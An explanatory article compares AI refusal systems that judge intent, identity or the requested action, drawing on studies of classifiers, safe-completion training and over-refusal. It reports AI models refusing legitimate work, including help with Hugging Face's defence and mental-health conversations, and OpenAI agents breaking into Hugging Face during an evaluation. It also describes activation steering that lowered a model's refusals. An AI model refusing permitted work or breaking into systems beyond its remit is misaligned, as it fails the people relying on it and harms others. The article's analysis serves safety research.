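# Should AI Refusals Depend on Intent, Identity or the Requested Action?

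## The three things a refusal system can judge

Companies build AI chatbots to refuse some requests. A refusal system is everything that determines whether a chatbot answers: the model's training, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and rules attached to the user's account. It can judge a request by the user's reason for asking, the user's identity, or what the answer would contain or do. The choice matters for requests that a well-meaning person and a dangerous one would word the same way, but makes little difference for a cake recipe or an open request for help with a murder.

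A request to find security flaws in a piece of code could come from the programmer who maintains it and wants to check it before a release, or from an intruder who has copied it and wants a way in. The harm also depends on how far the answer goes. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a test of ten language models on 430 software flaws, gives the example of an old flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. An analysis of the flaw explains that PHP handles a certain error badly and can write outside its proper memory. A proof of concept supplies an input that makes PHP crash, which shows that the flaw is real. An exploit gives an attacker remote control of a server.

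A dual-use request is one whose answer could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The danger of such an answer comes from its uplift, which is how much it adds to the user's existing ability to do harm. Saebo and colleagues tried to measure uplift for proofs of concept, which demonstrate security flaws. Security experts graded each one on a four-step scale, from merely showing that the flaw is reachable to already doing what an attacker needs. The researchers then gave proofs of concept to two AI agents and asked for working exploits. An agent running a DeepSeek model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks when given a top-grade proof of concept, compared with 15 without it. Neither agent succeeded on any of the nine tasks with bottom-grade proofs of concept. The grades therefore reflect real differences in uplift, but they are rough, since any two experts gave the same proof of concept the same grade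 only about half the time.

### What each filter takes as evidence

An intent filter judges a request by the user's stated or apparent purpose, based on the reason the user gives, the phrasing and the earlier conversation. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife but refuse if the user adds that the knife is for killing a sister. That case is easy because the user states the harmful purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder one, in which three leading models refused one request and carried out another that asked for identical actions and differed only in its preamble.

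An identity filter decides by who the user is. The user may claim an identity, the system may guess it, or someone may verify it, and these kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. A claim such as "I am a nurse" is about as reliable as a claimed purpose, because the user can type either without proof. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Whether it is safe to answer depends on who is asking and why, and users can easily fabricate any evidence of this in the chat. Wybitul instead proposes ID checks, institutional affiliations and government certificates. These are harder to fake, but they do not reveal a user's purpose, and a certified virologist could still intend harm.

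An action filter decides by the task requested or the answer produced, whoever asks and why. Linder and colleagues grade requests this way, by how much of an attack the model would be carrying out, and the code-scanning example runs through their whole scale:

- Scanning for syntax errors and unused imports contributes nothing to an attack.
- Scanning for common security flaws contributes a little, since an attacker would still have to exploit them.
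- Writing exploits for the flaws as well is the main technical work of an attack.
- Finding live targets and running the exploits against them is nearly all of it.

Linder and colleagues also score four other things: the harm if the attack succeeds, the expertise involved, the benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users make such a request. The last score reintroduces a guess about the asker. They acknowledge that a rare request is a weak sign of malice and that plenty of honest work is also rare.

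A system that judges only content treats the maintainer and the intruder the same. A user can also evade this check by splitting a harmful project into pieces that each look innocent. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign, run largely with AI, that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where many small contributions added up to a serious attack.

### Where the filters act

OpenAI says it protects against cyber abuse in layers: refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Other developers use similar layers, and each layer is better suited to some filters (intent, identity or requested action) than to others.

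A model first learns in training, from examples and rewards, which requests to decline. When it decides, it usually has little to go on except the conversation, which is one reason early chatbots relied so heavily on apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's older policy on illicit behaviour as effectively binary: the model refused if a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or too closely resembled a prompt that did, and otherwise complied in full. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, think this was appropriate for early models such as the GPT-4 of 2023, which did not reason before answering. But the training concentrated on when to refuse and taught the model much less about what makes an answer unsafe.

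Their example shows the weakness. They asked o3, a later OpenAI model with the same kind of training, for the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious, although the information requested was the same. This is a single pair of prompts, picked by people arguing for a replacement, so it shows that the failure happened but not how common it was. The replacement was safe completion, which means answering as helpfully as possible while leaving out content that would enable harm.

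The action filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system outside the model that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that classifiers check every request to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, along with everything else the model reads, such as files and search results. In the code example, users may have these models scan source code for vulnerabilities, but a request to generate an exploit can trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model handles the blocked request.

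In cybersecurity, most refusals now seem to come from classifiers. Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 refusals from seven closed-weight models (models whose makers do not release them for download), and 99.5% came from the provider's content filters or fallbacks. We can't infer from this how the models would behave without these safeguards. With GPT-6 Astra, nearly every refusal was immediate, so the model itself had no chance to decline.

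Account rules apply before the conversation starts, which makes them the natural place for an identity filter. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Everyone else may still use the generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code, though nothing in a file proves who owns it. Account rules and classifiers also overlap, since Anthropic is starting to factor signs of an account's trustworthiness into what its classifiers block.

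All of these layers make mistakes. A false positive, also called over-refusal, is a legitimate request that the system blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it answers. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 guide from the security company Irregular, treats both as unavoidable under any policy for dual-use requests. Saebo and colleagues describe one false positive. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Leading AI agents refused to help Hugging Face with its defence, so the company switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

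The benchmark results look similar. Five of the seven closed-weight models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted as safe. They included the two lower grades of proof of concept, so a model that helped with every analysis and refused everything else would have refused 27% of safe requests. The best of the five did almost exactly that. The three open-weight models hardly ever refused, and they completed about 60% of the risky tasks.

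Some false positives are deliberate. Classifiers miss some harmful requests, and users find jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Choosing the size of this safety margin means deciding how many honest users to turn away to stop one more dishonest user.

### A rule for deciding

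A small piece of arithmetic makes that choice easier to see. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not any company's policy. Let p be the chance that the asker will misuse the answer, H the added harm if that happens, and B the benefit to a legitimate asker. The system should answer when

(1 − p)B > pH.

The left side is the expected benefit and the right side is the expected harm. H includes only the harm added by uplift, so it is small for information the user could have found in a textbook.

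For an answer that could contribute to a disaster, the benefit of helping a legitimate asker (B) might be 1 and the harm from helping a misuser (H) might be 1,000,000. If one asker in 100,000 would misuse the answer, the expected harm is 10 and the expected benefit is just under 1, so the system should refuse. If only one in 10,000,000 would misuse it, the expected harm is 0.1, so the system should answer. Expected harm equals expected benefit when the share of askers who would misuse the answer is p = B/(B + H), which is about one in a million here.

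| Situation | p | H | B | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown asker, full answer | 1/100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | about 1 | 10 | Refuse |
| Asker adds a reason anyone could type | 1/100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | about 1 | 10 | Refuse |
| Asker shows a credential that is hard to fake | 1/10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | about 1 | 0.1 | Answer |
| Unknown asker, limited answer | 1/100,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0.1 | Answer |

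The published idea closest to this rule is a thought experiment in Claude's Constitution. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them, so that each answer is effectively a policy. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could do harm with them. Others are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. The rule gives the same result when B is 1 and H is 0.1, since answering is then better than refusing even if nine in ten askers are malicious. Unlike the rule, the constitution also takes into account that a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows.

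Evidence about intent or identity works by changing p. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, determines the size of the change. The new odds of misuse equal the old odds multiplied by the chance that a dishonest user would supply the evidence, divided by the chance that an honest user would. If half of honest askers can produce a certain certificate but only one dishonest asker in 200 can, the ratio is 1/100. Seeing the certificate then lowers p from one in 100,000 to about one in 10,000,000, which is the move from the first row of the table to the third. If dishonest users claim to work in security as readily as honest ones do, the ratio is near 1 and the claim barely changes p. Honest users almost never announce a plan to hurt someone, so such an announcement raises p a lot.

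If the system asks everyone for the certificate, failing to produce it also becomes evidence, which hurts honest people who don't have one. With the same figures, that failure roughly doubles p, enough to make the system refuse a request it would otherwise have narrowly accepted.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* that even a clever system cannot, in general, find advice that helps only the honest. They model a game between an attacker and a defender in which one side's gain is the other's loss, with an AI whose advice reaches both. If the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, the attacker can work it out too, and can then find his own best strategy by solving some linear equations. The AI therefore cannot be fully helpful to the defender in every such game and still keep the attacker from his best strategy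 in even one. Most conversations are not zero-sum games, and Mattsson and colleagues say they chose this setting because it lets them define help and harm precisely.

The AI could try to learn whom it is advising by vetting users or asking follow-up questions. Mattsson and colleagues note that this helps only to the extent that the AI can check what users tell it, and only if posing as a defender is more trouble for an attacker than the advice is worth. Both conditions affect the ratio in Bayes' rule, because they determine how much less likely an attacker is to pass the checks than a real defender.

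An action filter lowers H by limiting the answer and leaves p unchanged. In the last row of the table, the limited answer carries a hundredth of the harm and half the benefit, and an unknown asker can have it. Real answers may not separate benefit from harm this well, but Mattsson and colleagues construct one game in which they do. It has four equally likely situations. Only the defender's choice matters in two of them, and only the attacker's matters in the other two. An AI that reveals the situation only in the defender's two cases raises the defender's expected score from 1/2 to 3/4, while one that reveals every situation leaves it at 1/2. In another of their games, both players are searching for the same treasure, and no public hint about its location can help the defender.

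## Judging the purpose of a request

A model that judges purpose has to infer it from the user's words, which it learns to do mainly in refusal training. Yuan and colleagues describe the method that OpenAI used for o1 and o3, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Every training prompt that touches on safety belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written policy. The training then runs as follows:

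1. The trainers attach the policy to a prompt and give both to an existing reasoning model. They tell it to consult the policy, decide whether to comply or refuse, and answer accordingly.
2. They record its reasoning and its answer. Another model, which can also see the policy, acts as a judge and throws out the examples with unsafe answers.
3. They train the new model on the remaining examples, but without the policy in the prompt. The new model has to reproduce reasoning that refers to a policy it can't see, so it learns what the policy contains.
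4. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises on prompts and earns a reward that depends on whether it refused correctly.

The user's real purpose plays no part in any of these steps. Whether a prompt should be refused depends on how it reads under the policy, and the model learns which kinds of wording go with refusal. Yuan and colleagues consider this effective against openly malicious requests. It is much less reliable when the wording reveals little about the user's purpose.

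Given two prompts about fireworks, o3 answered the one phrased in engineering terms and refused the blunter one, which shows that the model responds to wording. Neither prompt gave a purpose, and since the material is common in fireworks, either sender could have been preparing a display.

Yuan and colleagues also print parts of o3's reasoning. For the engineering version, o3 described the request as one for technical calculations and planned a concise answer. For the blunter version, it classed the request as instructions for using an explosive or incendiary device, cited the policy forbidding these, and refused. Yuan and colleagues conclude that o3 puts too much weight on the user's intent. But neither passage discusses why the user is asking, and o3 seems to have classified the same task in two ways because of the phrasing. If so, refusal training taught it to recognise requests that sound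 like wrongdoing, which is only a rough substitute for recognising bad intent. The excerpts are abridged, though, and a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affected its answer.

### A model's estimate of intent

Researchers can also look for a judgement about the user in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* with three small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. For each of about 58,000 conversations and adversarial prompts, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of the user, including gender, income and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. The answers record the model's judgements about the user, which may be wrong.

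They then trained a small add-on with two halves. The first compresses the model's activations at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers. The second feeds those numbers into another copy of the same model, which has not seen the conversation. They trained the add-on until the second copy answered the questions about the user much as the first did. Because the second copy had no other information about the conversation, the 128 numbers had to encode the first copy's representation of the user. To edit that representation, Holmov and colleagues averaged the numbers for users the model classified as adversarial, did the same for users it classified as benign, and shifted the activations along the difference between the two averages.

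The researchers tested the effect on refusals only in Llama-3.1-8B, using harmful requests from the public test set StrongREJECT. The model normally refused 98% of them. When the researchers pushed its estimate of the user's intent towards benign, it refused 62% of the same requests. Some of that drop came from disturbing the model at all, since pushes of the same size in random directions lowered refusals to 87% on average, as did changing the user's estimated gender from female to male. Roughly 25 of the 36 percentage points are therefore attributable to the change in estimated intent.

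So in this model, an internal estimate of the user helps cause refusals. Holmov and colleagues think 62% of refusals remained because the model also judges the request itself, but the edit may have changed the estimate only partly. Refusals levelled off as they made the edit stronger, which favours their explanation.

The experiment doesn't show that the estimate is accurate or that larger models work the same way. The edit requires direct access to the model's internals, so the experiment also doesn't show that a user could get the same effect by typing a reassuring sentence. Another of the researchers' results suggests that a model may represent stated and inferred traits differently. They trained simple detectors on messages in which users described themselves outright. The detectors scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where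 guessing would score about 0.34. These scores average over all 13 traits, so they are weak evidence about intent in particular.

"Intent" may also be too precise a name for what they edited. In all three models, the direction from adversarial to benign was nearly the same as the directions from hostile to conversational and from sceptical of AI to trusting. The average similarity was 0.91, where 1 means identical. A model that represents these traits so similarly may have trouble distinguishing dangerous users from users who are merely rude.

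### The case for using purpose

An open statement of a harmful purpose is strong evidence, and a refusal system should take it into account. OpenAI kept a rule for this even when it moved to safe completion. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse politely and withhold even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise not assist anyone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others, such as someone who asks how to get unsupervised access to children. These rules rarely affect honest users, though a novelist or someone with a dark sense of humour might occasionally trigger one. They don't stop dangerous users who don't state their purpose.

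A model also gives better answers when it is told the purpose of a request. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using 398 requests that sound harmful, each paired with an innocent purpose based on contexts that human annotators had checked. In one, a user taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media. For each request, the researchers drew up a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would serve the innocent purpose, and removed anything that could enable misuse. Given only the request, the 14 models tested supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist. When the same message also explained the purpose, they supplied between about 25% and 72%, with every model supplying roughly two to three times as much as before. The models evidently had the information but either withheld it or failed to identify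 it as what the user needed.

The constitution also makes a moral argument, that a user who lies to get help shares the blame for the result. People judge each other this way too. A locksmith who opens a door for a convincing liar is less to blame than one who knowingly helps a burglar. But the owner of the house loses the same things in both cases. The liar's share of the blame is therefore a better reason to accept an unverified story when the possible harm is modest than when it is catastrophic. The constitution likewise tells Claude to withhold content that would give real help to someone seeking to cause mass deaths, even when the user is probably asking for a legitimate reason such as vaccine research.

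### Company rules on unverified reasons

When Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, it described the document as a crucial part of training but conceded that Claude's answers may not always live up to it (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026).

Its main way of handling a reason that nobody can check is a thought experiment in which 1,000 users send the same message. Suppose the message asks how burglars defeat a common type of lock and says the sender is writing a crime novel. The senders would include novelists, people curious about locks, and perhaps a few burglars using the novel as an excuse. A general explanation would teach the burglars little that they couldn't easily find elsewhere, so Claude could give one even if it doubted that the novel existed. If the message asked how to get into a particular building, the novel would be a poor reason to help, because even one burglar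 among the thousand could do real damage.

This exercise still uses the stated purpose, since messages that give a reason may come from a different mix of people than messages that don't. But much of the decision now depends on what harm the answer would do if misused, which is what an action filter is designed to assess.

The constitution also warns against assuming bad intent without need, refusing a reasonable request because of unlikely harms, and mistaking a request for a harmful one because of superficial features. The last is close to what o3 did with the fireworks prompts. Anthropic also wants businesses to be able to use Claude for many kinds of work without always justifying themselves. Together, these rules make a user's stated reasons matter most for requests that fall between everyday ones, which shouldn't need a reason, and help with mass killing, which no reason can justify.

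OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer. Memory could somewhat strengthen evidence of purpose, because months of questions about a chemistry degree are harder to fake than one sentence mentioning it.

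Much of this guidance is about working out what users want so that the model can help them. The Spec's value of "harm minimization", under which models should respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, matters more for deciding whether users are dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so offer little guidance on difficult cases. If he is right, the examples will help least with requests like the fireworks prompts, which well-meaning and malicious users may word identically.

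### The case against using purpose

A filter that rewards good reasons encourages dishonest users to invent them, since anyone can type a false one. Zheng and colleagues' results for requests with no stated reason show that such a filter also penalises honest people who don't think to explain themselves.

The model can instead look for signs of bad intent that the user didn't mean to give, such as odd phrasing or an aggressive tone. This works poorly because honest users vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people each send a request about a sensitive subject and ten of them mean harm. A filter flags six of those ten requests, but also 5% of the honest ones. The model would then refuse about 500 honest people to stop six dangerous ones, and four dangerous people would still get an answer. About 99% of the flagged requests would come from honest users.

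*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, includes accounts from people whom chatbots misread. One man was chatting about how alcohol tired him more as he got older when the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He said it no longer seemed to be on his side, and he began to wonder what would happen to the information he had given it. Another user, who was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer, got a message saying the system couldn't break curses for her. She found such replies insulting. These individual accounts can't show how often chatbots misread people. The chatbots also seem to have reacted to the subject as much as to any supposed motive, though the result for the user is the same.

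Models may be especially likely to misread people who are upset. If a model's representation of bad intent overlaps with its representation of hostility, as it did in the three models Holmov and colleagues studied, the model could treat an angry or distrustful user as more dangerous than a calm one. They didn't test this with real users, so it remains only a concern.

A company might hope to fix the problem by instructing its model to judge more carefully. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how far such instructions can help. They wrote eight families of system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation. Each family had a different priority, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or asking for clarification, and came in three levels of detail. They tested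 the prompts on 13 models, using the same requests.

A model that starts refusing more unsafe requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated the two with signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z turns each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

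d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

measures its reluctance to refuse. A lower c means more refusals of both kinds.

The instructions mostly changed c. It averaged 0.55 under prompts that told the model to answer and 0.30 under prompts that told it to refuse, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. Spelling out the conditions for a rule and adding a default for uncertain cases lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but barely changed d′, which went from 2.36 to 2.41. Lowering c while d′ stays the same makes a model answer fewer unsafe requests but refuse more safe ones. By these formulas, if a model with a d′ of 2.4 had its c lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, it would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests instead of 76%, and about 6.7% of safe ones instead of 4.5%.

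Differences between models were far larger than differences between prompts, which suggests that developers who want better judgement should consider changing the model or its training before rewriting the instructions. The comparisons between models are rough, though, because the study tested each of the three leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 different requests due to cost, while it tested the ten open-weight models on 850. The system prompts were also simpler than those of real products, which usually combine many goals.

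### Asking before refusing

If a request's purpose is unclear from its wording, the model could ask. The constitution tells Claude to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it also counts asking too many questions as a fault in simple tasks that Claude carries out on its own.

Many of the people in Tang and colleagues' study wanted this. The researchers surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The man who had been talking about alcohol suggested that a chatbot could restate what he seemed to mean and ask whether that was right. One professional discussed a chatbot's refusal to tell a user where to find methamphetamine. She understood the refusal, but in a clinic she would have asked what the person hoped to get from the drug. The person might say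 that a landlord would accept it in place of rent, which calls for a different kind of help. Another professional said clinicians assess suicidal thoughts by asking about a plan, then the means to carry it out, then past attempts, and grow more concerned with each yes.

These interviews with a small group of volunteers are good evidence of what people want, but they don't show whether it works. The interviewers also gave participants six design ideas to discuss, which may have steered some of the answers. Clinicians ask questions mostly to find out what a patient needs, but a chatbot that is trying to prevent misuse also has to deal with users who may have a reason to lie to get the information.

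Zheng and colleagues come closer to testing the remedy, because they measured what happens after a user explains. They simulated 5,970 conversations that began with the harmful-sounding requests, using an AI model to write the user's later messages according to a script. In some conversations the user clarified the innocent purpose at least once, while in others the user only protested, reworded the request or made neutral remarks such as "I see". The table gives results for four of the 14 models. The first three columns of figures show how much of the checklist the model supplied, and the last two show how often it produced harmful content.

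| Model | Checklist: first reply | Checklist: whole conversation, no clarification | Checklist: whole conversation, with clarification | Harmful content: first reply | Harmful content: whole conversation, with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 31.4% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
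| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Honest users got much more help when they explained their purpose. The next reply then covered 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than the model's average, whereas a reply to a protest covered 7.1 points less. So the models responded to reasons and mostly resisted pressure, as one would hope. Replies to neutral remarks contained the least information. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models become more cautious when users disengage, but a simpler explanation is that neutral remarks such as "I see" don't request any information.

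The clarifications also came with more harmful content in all 14 models. Part of the increase comes from how Zheng and colleagues counted, because they marked a whole conversation as harmful if it contained one harmful reply, and longer conversations have more chances to contain one. Conversations without a clarification also became more harmful, but by less. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, GPT-5.4's replies rose from 1.4 in the first reply to 2.1 without a clarification and 2.7 with one. Conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as those in which the model had helped from the start.

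This benchmark simulates only honest users. A dishonest user could type the same explanation, and a model that sees only the conversation could not tell the difference. The improvement for honest users therefore also measures what a liar could gain, except that the checklist leaves out anything dangerous. The last column of the table is a better guide to the danger, and its values vary widely. When given an explanation, Claude Haiku 4.5 more than doubled the useful information it gave and produced only a little more harmful content.

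The models in that test also never had to ask anything, since the users volunteered their reasons. When Gupta and Tanwisuth instructed models to ask, 47.4% of responses sought clarification, compared with 32.3% under the other prompts. Most of the responses that sought clarification were to test items about conflicting instructions, so the figures don't measure how often a model would question a risky request. Models told to ask also had a slightly lower d′ than models told to answer directly (2.28 against 2.46). But the researchers counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so a model that answered a dangerous request with a question scored lower even though it had disclosed nothing. The labels are also rough, since a small AI model assigned them from the response alone, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with 72.

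None of the three studies covers the full exchange, in which a model asks a question, honest and dishonest users reply, and the model then decides. Asking is likely to help more when honest and dishonest users need different things. If the model asks the would-be impersonator what the work is for, it may learn that an analysis of how celebrities write online would be enough. A liar who gave the same reply would get the same analysis, which is of little use for fraud. In other cases both kinds of user need exactly the same thing, such as a working exploit for a security flaw. When asked, the user can then only give another reason that the model can't check.

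## Training a model to limit what its answer contains

Safe completion relies less on reasons the model can't check, because the decision depends mainly on what the answer contains. OpenAI introduced this training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues explain that OpenAI used it for both the reasoning and chat versions of the model.

### What the policy forbids

Under safe completion, each category of prompt still has a written policy, but the policy now defines which answers are unsafe rather than which prompts to refuse. For illicit behaviour, an answer is unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, revealing sensitive data and suggesting ideas can all do this. The policy treats general information as safe, but not highly actionable or targeted help. In an example from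 Yuan and colleagues, a user asks which strategies work best for car thieves, and the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods but nothing more specific.

Meaningful facilitation is close to uplift and just as hard to judge from a conversation. Advice on rescuing a failed laboratory procedure could be exactly what a skilled person needs but useless to a beginner. Anyone applying the test has to assume how skilled the user is, and Yuan and colleagues don't specify what level to assume.

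As an exception to the policy, the model should still refuse users who plainly state a harmful aim. When a user's purpose is unclear, the model can limit what its answer contains, so it no longer has to choose between a full answer and a refusal.

### Learning to answer in part

The training has the same two stages that OpenAI used for o3. The first stage differs in the instructions to the existing model that writes the training examples. For o3, they told it to comply or refuse. For safe completion, they offer three kinds of response:

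- **Direct answer:** the model answers in full, because the request is harmless.
- **Safe completion:** the model gives general guidance without operational detail, because the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright.
- **Refusal with redirection:** the model declines, briefly explains why and offers a constructive alternative, because it can't safely fulfil even part of the request.

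Yuan and colleagues give one training example of a refusal with redirection. A user asks whether they could pay only for some gum and walk out of the shop with a pair of earbuds in a bag. In its reasoning, the model cites the rule against actionable help with theft. It then declines, points out that shoplifting is illegal and recommends saving up for the earbuds. This answer is safe and polite, but the user presumably already knew that they could buy the earbuds. Redirection is much more useful when the user has a legitimate goal that the model can serve in another way.

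### How the reward works

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, two AI graders score the model's answers. The graders read the prompt and the final answer but not the model's reasoning. One gives a safety score, s, which is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and something in between for minor or borderline violations. The other gives a helpfulness score, h, also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering relevant alternatives. The reward is

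r = h × s.

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars. With invented scores, the rewards might look like this:

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for stealing a particular model | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad overview of well-known methods | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Overview with one detail that is slightly too specific | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

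Training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The old reward depended only on whether the model refused correctly, so if the policy called for a refusal here, a flat refusal would have been ideal and a careful overview a mistake. Under the new reward, the overview scores six times as high as the flat refusal, and the full instructions score zero, however useful they are.

The last row shows a possible weakness, in that the slightly unsafe answer earns more than the safe overview because its extra helpfulness outweighs the penalty. An answer with an h of 0.8 beats the overview whenever its s is above 0.75 (0.6/0.8). How often this happens depends on how heavily the grader penalizes minor violations.

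The formula also gives the model little reason to prefer a flat refusal to a dangerous answer, since both would earn 0 if the refusal were completely unhelpful. The model therefore needs a third option, such as a refusal that offers something useful, and the first stage of training teaches it to produce one. Both points follow from the formula, and Yuan and colleagues don't report whether either caused problems in practice.

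The formula has no term for p, the chance that the user would misuse the answer. The policy's writers have to account for p when they set the limit on detail. That limit then applies to nearly everyone who sends the prompt, so safe completion is mainly an action filter.

Anthropic described a similar aim in February 2025. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic's training for Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured answers that were both within policy and more helpful, though it didn't explicitly combine separate scores in this way.

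### How well it worked

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair resembled o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, and differed only in safety training. One model learned refusals and the other learned safe completion. The product pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These two also differed in architecture, training data and general ability, so a difference in their results could have several causes.

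The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic. About two-thirds concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest concerned hate, sexual content or sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. An AI grader marked each answer as safe or unsafe under the relevant policy. The researchers then averaged helpfulness scores, from 1 to 4, over the safe answers only. They also used an AI model to classify the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious from the wording alone. Its labels were cautious, so some of the "malicious" prompts were arguably dual-use.

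A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risks, including prompts that only sounded dangerous. Finally, human reviewers compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five people judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer and without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Measure | Controlled pair: refusal training, then safe completion | Product pair: o3, then GPT-5 Thinking |
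|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts | Improved | Up 9 percentage points |
| Safety on malicious prompts | About the same | Up 10 percentage points |
| Safety on biology prompts | About the same | Improved substantially |
| Human reviewers: answer is safe | 87%, then 90% | 85%, then 90% |
| Human reviewers: answer is the more helpful one | 30%, then 53% | 32%, then 56% |

The controlled pair better isolates the effect of the training. The training made answers to dual-use prompts safer, which was its main purpose, but had little effect on safety for other prompts. GPT-5's 10-point gain on malicious prompts may therefore be due in large part to its other differences from o3. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn safe completion better, which could also explain the larger gain. Testing that would require a controlled pair of stronger models, which they didn't have.

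Safe completion made the controlled model slightly less safe in one area, malicious prompts about illicit acts. A model that tries to offer something useful will sometimes reveal too much, which a flat refusal can't do. The reward could add to the problem by favouring small violations that make an answer much more helpful. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor, and their measurements of severity support this.

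For those measurements, an AI grader that hadn't seen the policy rated how much harm each answer could do and how likely that harm was. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less severe. On the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Because these percentages leave out safe answers, a model could lower its figure just by giving more mildly unsafe ones. But when Yuan and colleagues counted all the answers to the main set of prompts, they still found that milder failures had replaced severe ones.

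Helpfulness rose in both pairs. In the controlled pair, it rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts, by about half a point for the biology prompts, and by more than a point for malicious prompts. The gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it sounds because the scale gives 1 to an outright refusal, 2 to an answer that offers only safety education, and 3 to one that provides useful alternatives. A model can gain a point just by replacing "I can't help with that" with a warning about the dangers. The gain in biology is harder to dismiss, because many of those prompts were dual-use and safety stayed about the same.

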